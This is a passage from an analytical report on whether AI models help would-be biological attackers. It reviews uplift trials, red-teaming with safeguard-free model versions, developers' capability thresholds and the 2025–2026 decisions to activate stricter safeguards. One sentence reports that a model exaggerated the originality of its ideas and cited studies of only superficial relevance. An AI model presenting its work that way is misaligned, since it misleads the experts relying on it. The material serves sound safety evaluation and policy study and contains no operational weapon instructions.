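Walsh also objected to reducing long answers to single numbers. All of RAND's plans were unlikely to succeed, but the reasons may have differed, and a defender would want to know them. In OpenAI's trial, someone who missed an early step also lost the points for later steps that depended on it, and so could score about the same as someone who had found nothing useful. This could hide uplift, but the rule is reasonable for measuring whether an answer would work, because an attack with a missing early step fails. It is too harsh only if the attacker would later notice and fill the gap, which a determined person with more than five hours might well do.

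Walsh was also concerned about who can run such trials. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, while outside researchers may be unable to get the safeguard-free versions needed to make a null result informative. OpenAI's trial illustrates the first problem and RAND's exercise the second. Peppin and colleagues also note that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of the early studies, so any weakness in its approach could affect several results.

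Peppin and colleagues, several of whom work for AI companies, reviewed this evidence at the end of 2024. Their conclusion was more reassuring than Walsh's: the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack. They based this partly on the fact that no study with an internet-only group had shown a significant increase. That is weak support, because these studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In both trials that included a version of the model without safeguards, the people using it did somewhat better.

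Peppin and colleagues' stronger reason is that getting information is only an early step in an attack. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. If nearly everyone else would fail at the physical work, a better plan would rarely lead to an attack.

But this argument does not show that models were unable to help. It explains the absence of attacks by users' inability and by obstacles that AI does not affect, so it would hold even if the models gave excellent advice. It also assumes that good advice would not make the physical work much easier. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no experiment linking access to information with success at later stages, and they recommend studying the whole chain.

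### The case that models could already help

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), another RAND paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2024 exercise. Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' safety assessments create a false sense of security because they rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and on inadequate tests of what models know.

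They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb as evidence that a motivated person can master difficult practical work. They also examine past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases, they identify what makes a technical project succeed and argue that a language model can put it into words. If they are right, much supposedly tacit knowledge had just not been explained properly.

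They then asked three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a laboratory task they consider applicable to producing dangerous viruses. They report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude from this that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The dialogues are good evidence that models of late 2024 had the relevant knowledge, at least for this task, but much weaker evidence of uplift. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group using only the internet, and RAND's best-scoring cell had shown how much a careful reader could learn from published papers. Brent and McKelvey also held the conversations themselves, and a novice might have got less help from the models.

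The historical case also does not settle how important tacit knowledge is. One bomber's success proves that some people can teach themselves hard practical skills, but not how many who try will succeed, and making explosives is different from growing a virus. Mouton and colleagues cite a contrary example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attack failed because its members did not understand the organism they were using. Brent and McKelvey could reply that a chatbot might now fill that kind of gap. Deciding between these views would require people to follow a model's instructions in a laboratory, which nobody did in these studies.

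The disagreement between the two RAND papers is also smaller than it looks, because the 2024 exercise used models from the summer of 2023 and the dialogues used models from more than a year later. Models could have improved from poor assistants in 2023 to good ones by the end of 2024.

### Which kind of inability the evidence supports

OpenAI and Anthropic both saw small, uncertain gains in written work from models with refusals removed. The strongest version of the inability explanation, that the models could not help at all, is therefore probably wrong for GPT-4 and Claude 3. A weaker version fits better, in which the models helped a little but not enough to turn a bad plan into a workable one. RAND's scores support the weaker version for the public models of summer 2023, although refusals account for some of that result. OpenAI's scores support it for GPT-4 with refusals removed.

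Safeguards probably made little difference to the risk from these early models. Claude 3 gave less help with its safeguards on, but even without them it did not reach the level at which Anthropic planned to investigate further. An attacker who got past the refusals in early 2024 would have gained a somewhat faster and more accurate research assistant, but would still have had to do all the laboratory work.

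The evidence for model inability becomes much weaker towards the end of 2024. Meta's trial was the only one with a control group to cover any of the three models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, Llama 3.1 405B. It found no significant uplift, but Brent and McKelvey's dialogues suggest that all three models had at least some of the knowledge an attacker would need. Inability can explain the absence of attacks using these models only if people could not turn good instructions into results, or if the models' knowledge was inadequate for other steps.

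## The 2025 decisions to activate stricter biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) still cited the models' "own limitations" as the reason the company was confident they were safe to release. It added that even the most advanced of them, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. By mid-July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model under stricter biological safeguards because they could no longer be confident that it lacked the ability to pose such biological risks.

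### How a threshold turns test results into a decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Similarly, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

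Anthropic measures this help against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI uses those available in 2021. If they compared each model only with the previous one, each increase might look harmless even as the total became large.

Anthropic's policy required full testing once a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. The company then had to map the likely routes to an attack and run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's likely resources could not get useful results from a version without refusal training, and to forecast whether better prompting or further training would change these findings before the next round of testing. If it could not make this case, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold.

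Under the policy, Anthropic must therefore apply the stricter safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. An inconclusive test result has the same effect as one showing that the model is above it. Anthropic foresaw in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

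This makes sense because missing a dangerous ability could be far more costly than adding unneeded safeguards. In simplified form, a developer should add safeguards when

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* is the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is what the safeguards cost. If *L* were 50 times *C*, the developer should act whenever *p* exceeded 2%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why adding safeguards can be the right decision even for a model that probably lacks the ability.

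### Anthropic's attack-planning trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed and with tools for extended reasoning and online research. Anthropic hired the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and gave them no advice on how to use the tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

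| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. It attributes these limits to its "threat analysis" but does not give the calculation. It considered written plans a much weaker guide to danger than real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, but still used similar limits to be conservative.

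Both models stayed under these limits. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the 2.8 limit corresponds to a score of about 70%. People using Opus 4 averaged 63%, but Anthropic judged this too close to the limit to rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

The uncertainty in the figures supports that judgement. The system card does not define the ± values. If they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is 1.7 to 3.7. If they are 95% confidence intervals for the averages, the interval for the ratio is wider. Both intervals include 2.8, so a trial of this size could not show whether the model was above or below the limit.

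No group could have reached the upper limit, which was five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25% and the maximum score was 100%, so the highest possible ratio was 4. The ratio could therefore help to rule danger out, but it could not show that the model was over the limit. Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach. If it means a score of 80%, people using Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

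The group using Opus 4 scored 38 points higher than the internet-only group, a lead that is probably too large to be chance. The 2023 and 2024 studies, by contrast, found small or uncertain gains. Anthropic later compared the result with an earlier null result from a similar experiment and attributed the difference to better models.

However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to stop the plan from working, though people with Claude made substantially fewer of them. The trial is therefore good evidence of relative uplift in planning but poor evidence that the help was enough for an attack. Sonnet 4's result is also less certain than it looks, because participants used an earlier version that was probably weaker than the released one.

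### The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had run the same kind of trial for its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, the company first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times. Deloitte later updated its grading scheme, which lowered the figure to 1.53. By the revised figure, Sonnet 4 was a small advance on its predecessor and Opus 4 was a large one.

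The revision also shows how much these ratios depend on the grading. Changing the grading scheme apparently moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by almost 0.6, while Opus 4's ratio was less than 0.3 below the limit of 2.8. A different but equally reasonable list of key steps might have put Opus 4 over the limit.

After the earlier trials, Anthropic concluded that its models could not "reliably guide a novice malicious actor" through key practical steps (*Anthropic progress from our frontier red team*). The company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, but it had noticed some improvement on weapons-related tasks and expected later models to approach the threshold soon.

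Few other developers had comparable evidence. In a July 2025 table of seven leading companies, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial. The table evidently omits the trials that OpenAI and Meta ran on their 2023 and 2024 models, but it suggests that most companies were releasing new models without testing whether people could do more with them than without them.

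### The red-teaming and virology tests

Anthropic based its decision on more than the planning trial. Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity spent three days red-teaming the models, questioning versions with and without refusal training as an attacker might. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but in their view not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

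The automated tests gave a less uniform picture.

| Test | Level set in advance | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
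| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Near human level on three | Human level or better on three |

In the long virology tasks, the model worked as an agent and had to get every part of a multi-step process right. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the level that Anthropic would treat as positive evidence of dangerous ability, but the company wrote only that the scores increased its concern. Some restraint was reasonable, because the figure is the best of five attempts, and a novice might not recognise which attempt was best. Opus 4 also improved on earlier models mainly in the computer-based design work, and less in the laboratory instructions, where a novice is more likely to need help.

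Sonnet 4's scores on the same tasks were in the middle range, where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. To rule out ASL-3, the company had to consider the weaker planning result and the red-teamers' opinion as well, so its decision about Sonnet 4 also involved judgement.

The new models did not improve on the knowledge questions. Each beat the experts on 17 of the 33, compared with 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. A separate test of virology troubleshooting with images could no longer be used to rule anything out, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the experts' average of 22.1%. A model can therefore exceed the expert level on one test of dangerous knowledge and remain well below it on another, and nobody has shown which test better predicts what an attacker could do.

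### "Cannot rule out" and "shown"

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter standard, but could no longer rule it out because the model's results were clearly better.

"We cannot rule out that the model has the ability" is a much weaker claim than saying that it does. A developer can be unable to rule out an ability because the model is strong, because the tests are imprecise, or because the developer demands a great deal of proof. Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 after the release, and wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

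Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is even more reserved. It calls the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and argues that nobody can yet give a well-founded estimate of the risk. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described the danger more vividly in public. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, he said of attempts to make a dangerous virus that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". His statement is still not a finding that the model could help someone succeed.

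The new safeguards include filters that check users' messages and the model's answers as they are generated, and block a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitors for misuse afterwards and offers rewards to outside researchers who report weaknesses. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions. Anthropic designed these measures to prevent long, detailed assistance over weeks or months, not to block single facts that anyone could look up. A second set of measures protects the model from theft, mainly by criminals and other non-state groups.

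### OpenAI's High designation

OpenAI reached its own decision in steps. On 18 June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected coming models to reach the High threshold, which o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, had not reached. It said that waiting to see "whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards would be unacceptable. It thus refused to treat the absence of attacks as proof of safety, but it admitted that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

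On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, as its researcher Boaz Barak confirmed in a statement quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same reason for treating the company's next major model as High.

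Anthropic had measured a large jump between two models, whereas OpenAI saw only a small one. But OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that recent improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold. It therefore decided that it could not keep dismissing each small improvement as too little to matter.

The evidence for a jump in capability was limited. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, found that the model performed similarly to o3 and other earlier models. SecureBio, which tested a helpful-only version, also found it about as capable as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought the ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a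 malicious user.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced people would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These assessments are consistent with the user-inability explanation.

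OpenAI also ran a test with novices, but with the public safeguards on. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology answered two sets of questions about making biological threats, one with the agent and one without. On one topic the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other, 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI designed the test to detect only a large effect, at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results are evidence against a gain that large, but a smaller one is possible. The agent's refusals could also explain the results.

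The press sometimes reported the precaution as a finding about what the model could do. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The High threshold does describe that capability, but OpenAI had applied the classification without establishing that the model had it.

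### Whether activation shows that inability had ended

If the two decisions mark the point at which models became able to help, inability can explain the absence of attacks only until mid-2025. Some evidence suggests that they do mark that point. Anthropic's trial found a large gain in planning, its red-teamers noticed a qualitative change, and a second company, using different tests on a different model, became worried within two months. Anthropic also applied the stricter safeguards selectively. It kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, and as of September 2025 it had placed only the Opus 4 family under ASL-3.

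After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and before it had seen all the evidence, Anthropic decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards were needed and to start improving them through use. So Opus 4 would probably have launched under ASL-3 even if its test results had been somewhat weaker. The activation therefore adds little to what the tests already show about the model's ability.

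A simple calculation shows how little even a less settled policy would add. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A developer would activate safeguards for every model that has it, and also for half of those that do not, because it could not rule the ability out. Learning that the developer has activated them raises the probability only to

*0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%*

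If the developer had decided to activate them whatever the tests found, the probability would stay at 30%.

The decisions also had some evidence behind them. The gain from 25% to 63% in written plans is strong evidence against model inability for planning, at least against the strong claim that Opus 4 could not help. It is much weaker evidence against user inability, because the trial stopped at written plans and every plan had a critical failure. Anthropic's one early laboratory result came from a pilot with eight people, which was too small to settle the matter.

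Most likely, the models had become useful planning assistants by mid-2025 and neither company knew whether this was enough for a novice to complete an attack. The evidence of change is weaker for OpenAI, whose designation had more to do with the direction of progress than with anything new in ChatGPT agent.

### Why the later absence of attacks is hard to interpret

Before these decisions, safeguards were lighter and the companies attributed safety to what their models could not do. Afterwards, more capable models came with stricter safeguards. Inability and safeguards could therefore each explain an absence of attacks after mid-2025.

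Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors give a drug mainly to the patients they consider most at risk, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can mislead. Similarly, developers add safeguards to the models they consider most dangerous. The most informative case would be a capable model in public use without safeguards, which capability thresholds exist to prevent.

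Suppose the chance of no catastrophic attack in a year is 100% if the models cannot help attackers enough, and 99% if they can but safeguards block nearly everyone. A year without an attack then favours inability by a factor of only 100 ÷ 99, or about 1.01. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely at the start of the year would still think them almost equally likely at the end.

Stricter safeguards and greater capability did not arrive at exactly the same time, and the exceptions offer a little more information. OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT agent as nearly High, and Sonnet 4, released without ASL-3, raised planning scores by about 70%. No catastrophic attack is known from these models' time in public use, but that does not show that strict safeguards were unnecessary. These models were less capable than the ones that received the safeguards, so inability would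 explain the absence of attacks too. They also had some protection, since Sonnet 4 had refusal training and OpenAI had already put early versions of its new safeguards on o3.

Models from developers without comparable safeguards would make a better comparison, if they were equally capable. But if few people are willing to attack, a short period without attacks involving those models would still be weak evidence. An uplift trial with the safeguards removed, such as Anthropic's, avoids this problem, but it would have to test more than the volunteers' written plans to show whether the help was enough.

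## Developers' biological evaluations after the 2025 activation

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it had concluded only that it could not rule out the model's ability to help people with basic training make a biological weapon. Sixteen months later, it judged that a newer model did have this ability. By then it was also testing whether models could help experts develop weapons that nobody had made before.

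### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic sets a separate threshold for each danger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. Anthropic had applied nearly the same test to Opus 4.

The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, concerns a different attacker, such as a well-funded team that already has scientists and a laboratory but cannot recruit one of the few people who could lead the work. Anthropic thinks a shortage of these exceptional experts is what limits the development of new weapons, so a model reaches the threshold if it can functionally replace them.

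| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Known weapons: threshold likely reached. Novel weapons: not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Known weapons: treated as reached. Novel weapons: not reached, but a much less clear decision than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Known weapons: treated as reached. Novel weapons: not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Known weapons: reached. Novel weapons: not reached, with some uncertainty |
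| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Known weapons: treated as reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Novel weapons: not reached |

Anthropic's wording on known weapons has become firmer. In July, it wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as able to help significantly with such weapons, which could still be a precaution. In September, it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have this ability. Anthropic therefore no longer argues that its strongest models are safe to release because they are unable to help with known weapons. But a model can meet the threshold by giving significant help to a project that still fails.

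The decisions about novel weapons are less relevant to the absence of attacks, because an attacker could cause a catastrophe with a known pathogen. They are also hard to compare over time, because Anthropic changed how it defines the novel-weapons threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The later version requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among its policy changes.

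The new wording was in place by late May 2026, shortly before the hardest decision, which concerned Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic wrote that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the old definition, but it still allows Anthropic to say that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist. The change may have been a sensible attempt to describe the danger more exactly, but a model "below the threshold" in November could be more dangerous than one that would have exceeded it under the earlier wording.

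### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 by giving PhD-level participants a written task about reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 in late 2025.

The next spring, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. It had asked 33 PhD-level biologists to write protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario, some with AI and some with the internet alone. Participants with AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for the others. The difference was statistically significant, which in a trial this small requires an effect that is large relative to the variation between people. This result does not fit the strong form of the inability explanation, in which models add nothing to what a trained person can find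 online.

Graders did not consider even the best plan produced with Mythos Preview fully viable. This is more informative than the critical failures in the Opus 4 trial, because the participants were PhD-level biologists, who should be better than less trained people at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. If they could not produce a workable plan, a novice with the same model would probably do worse. However, "not fully viable" covers both a plan with one error that an attacker would discover in the first week and a plan that could never work. The participants also had limited time and no chance to try anything out.

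Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview had probably reached the threshold for known weapons is compatible with this result, because saving time counts as help whether or not the finished plan works. *CB Threat Models* reports that the company found the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time.

By then, scores had less influence on the decision because Anthropic had adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026 that put less emphasis on whether a model was above or below a fixed line and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2*, a summary of Mythos Preview's risk evaluations, notes that the assessment depended on judgement because the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests. Those tests could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model.

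### Working days saved by Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. An ordinary attacker would therefore be using Fable, with its safeguards on.

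To assess the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic gave 16 participants a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 a scenario about rare earths. Participants had 16 hours to complete the task using the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

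Participants using Mythos 5.2 did an estimated 15 days of work in 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, a speed-up of 7.5 times. The same calculation gives 4.2 times for Opus 5.5, if its participants also had 16 hours. Both figures depend on graders' estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken, which nobody tested. A long submission that cites many studies might take weeks to reproduce and still contain little that an expert would have chosen to write. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 exaggerated the originality of its ideas and cited studies of only superficial relevance, so some of the 15 days probably represent work of little value.

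Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no submission for any model had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one overall came from a team that already had expertise in bacteriophages. So Mythos 5.2 helped people produce plans much faster, but graders thought those plans were unlikely to work. Saving time helps attackers mainly if they can use it to make more attempts or fix what went wrong.

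In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. He thinks this small an improvement is unlikely to have made the difference, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed its decision. Anthropic's 2025 trial did have limits set in advance, so an outsider could at least check the result against them.

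Mowshowitz also expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." An example shows why average scores might miss it. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a team with a model has a 90% chance of success at four of them but only 5% at the last. The average across the steps is 73%, and the chance of completing the project is

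*0.9⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 3%*

If a new model, or a better way of using the old one, raises the success rate on the weak step to 90%, a rubric that averages over steps would show only a moderate improvement, to 90%. But the chance of completing the project would rise to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is eighteen times as high as before.

Anthropic has a partial answer, because its graders score feasibility separately. If a new model raised submissions' scores from 3 out of 10 to 8, a test before release should reveal it. The test would not reveal a technique that users invent six months later, which is part of Mowshowitz's concern. The exercises also require scarce experts for each model, and Anthropic has added few automated tests that could be repeated more often. As of September 2026, its newest known automated test for novel weapons was an RNA sequence design task introduced in May.

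### What other developers measure

Other companies define the dangerous ability differently, so two models on opposite sides of their own developers' thresholds may be equally capable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the Amazon study, compares the policies. OpenAI's threshold refers to novices, while Google DeepMind's refers to attackers with low to medium resources and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only Amazon's requires that a model let people "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which is closer to testing whether the model's help would be enough for an attack.

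OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on testing the model alone than on comparing groups of people. OpenAI classed GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.3 Codex answered 43.8% of questions correctly on ProtocolQA, a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts. In its late-2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold, even though leading models, including Gemini, had by then far outscored expert virologists on a test of virology troubleshooting. As in Anthropic's 2025 tests, models scored well above experts on one set of laboratory questions and below them on another. Both companies have since released stronger models.

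### Amazon's null result in biology

In July 2026, Amazon published the largest of the planning trials. People with Amazon's model did not write materially better plans for biological attacks than people without it, which contradicts Anthropic's trial.

Amazon tested an unreleased model on all four types of weapon. Two groups of participants each had six hours to plan an attack, one with only a search engine and the other with the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day, then had four hours on the second day to revise the plan with it. Each scenario gave participants an invented attacker with a life history and a budget, which was $7,500 except in the nuclear scenario. The nuclear scenario was about acquiring and smuggling material, so the experts did not estimate casualties for it.

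| Weapon type | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert level | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Historical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 3% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | – | – |

The chemical result is the most useful for separating the two kinds of inability. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced PhD-level teacher in 69% of the chemical plans, yet the plans were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Either the participants could not use good advice, or they could find enough of it online. In biology, the model's instruction reached that level in only 19% of plans, so the model's limits are a more likely reason for the null result there.

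The result has less force against Anthropic's findings than its size suggests. In biology, Amazon compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who did not. Under the standard assumptions of 80% power and a 5% significance level, the smallest difference such a comparison can reliably detect is

*2.8 × √(1/49 + 1/90) ≈ 0.5 standard deviations*

Correcting for testing many measures makes real uplift even harder to detect, as does Amazon's rule that a measure had to improve in both new and revised plans. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

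The two companies' studies also differed in their models, participants and time limits. Amazon's participants had little training in the field and only six hours. Anthropic's recent participants had PhDs, and its Opus 4 trial allowed up to two days. Amazon's result is decent evidence that the model it tested gave inexperienced people no large advantage in planning a biological attack quickly. Models from other developers, or more skilled users, could still show the gains that Anthropic found.

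Amazon's estimate that biological plans had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties is less solid than the comparison between groups. That estimate comes from the technical experts, while the operational experts, who specialise in terrorism, crime or security, put the chance at 19.6% for the same plans. Amazon used the lower figure, which is reasonable if the technical experts noticed fatal errors that the operational experts could not see. The higher figure would have put biology well over the 4% benchmark.

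That benchmark is itself uncertain. Amazon found 89 past biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Four caused ten or more, from which Amazon took 4% as an upper bound. A standard calculation gives a similar limit. If no plot out of 89 succeeded, the highest success rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is

*1 − 0.05^(1/89) ≈ 3.3%*

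The technical experts' estimate of 2.6% is just below this, so it gives no reason to think that model-assisted plans were more dangerous than the historical record allows. However, it cannot rule out that they were more dangerous than past plots.

Radiological weapons were the exception, with material uplift slightly above Amazon's limit. The gain came mainly from the technical quality of plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model. Technical experts gave those plans a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans that participants wrote without the model and then revised with it. People who start with their own plan may keep its basic weaknesses, though the trial cannot confirm this.

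Amazon then added training examples aimed at the radiological problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The changed model no longer exceeded the limits, but Amazon gives no scores for the retest, so readers cannot tell whether the uplift disappeared or only fell below the limits. Still, a drop in uplift after the safeguards were added is what one would expect if safeguards, rather than inability, prevented the released model from helping. Amazon therefore has better evidence for the safeguards explanation for radiological weapons than most developers have for biology.

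### Reflection's comparison with another model

Reflection, which lets anyone download its Beam model, asked a different question in November 2026. Its small trial compared people using Beam with people using Kimi K3, a model that was already available, rather than with people who had only the internet. The total gain from Beam has two parts:

*Beam over the internet = (Kimi K3 over the internet) + (Beam over Kimi K3)*

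Reflection measured only the last part, the uplift that Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. This is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker who can already use Kimi K3 gains only that difference. But it does not test the inability explanation, which depends on the total uplift. And if every developer compared its model only with the best one already released, small increases could add up without anyone measuring the total. The fixed baselines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are meant to prevent this.

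The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Beam refused harmful requests or steered away from them 88.9% of the time, averaged over several types of harm and over turns in a conversation. That rate is high for a downloadable model, but someone who has the files can alter the model, and Reflection cannot add filters to a copy running on another person's computer. For such a model, ability therefore matters much more than the refusal rate.

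### Why the uplift ratios do not form a trend

Anthropic's three best-known ratios appear to show uplift falling as models improve.

| Model | Participants | Written task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Hired through two contractors | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level | Virus reconstruction | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | PhD-level biologists | Catastrophic biological scenario | 1.73 (0.64 ÷ 0.37) |

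Nobody believes that Mythos Preview knew less biology than Opus 4. The ratio fell at least partly because the internet-only group did better. It scored 25% in the Opus 4 trial and 37% in the Mythos Preview trial, which leaves less room for improvement. If *b* is the score without AI and the maximum score is 1, then

*highest possible ratio = 1 ÷ b*

The highest possible ratio was 4 in the Opus 4 trial but 2.7 in the Mythos Preview trial. If Anthropic had kept the 2.8 limit it used for Opus 4, participants with Mythos Preview could have written perfect plans without exceeding it.

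AI access raised scores by 38 percentage points with Opus 4 and 27 with Mythos Preview. As a share of the marks that the internet-only group had missed, the gains were 51% and 43%. Participants with AI scored almost the same in both cases, 63% and 64%. Both measures of gain suggest a decline, but a harder task or stricter graders could have produced these results even if the newer model was much more helpful. PhD-level participants may also have needed less help with the easy parts, leaving only the hardest marks to gain.

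Grading can change even when the task looks the same, as happened when Deloitte revised the Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores. The internet baseline also changes, since websites now contain more AI-written explanations.

### What can still be compared

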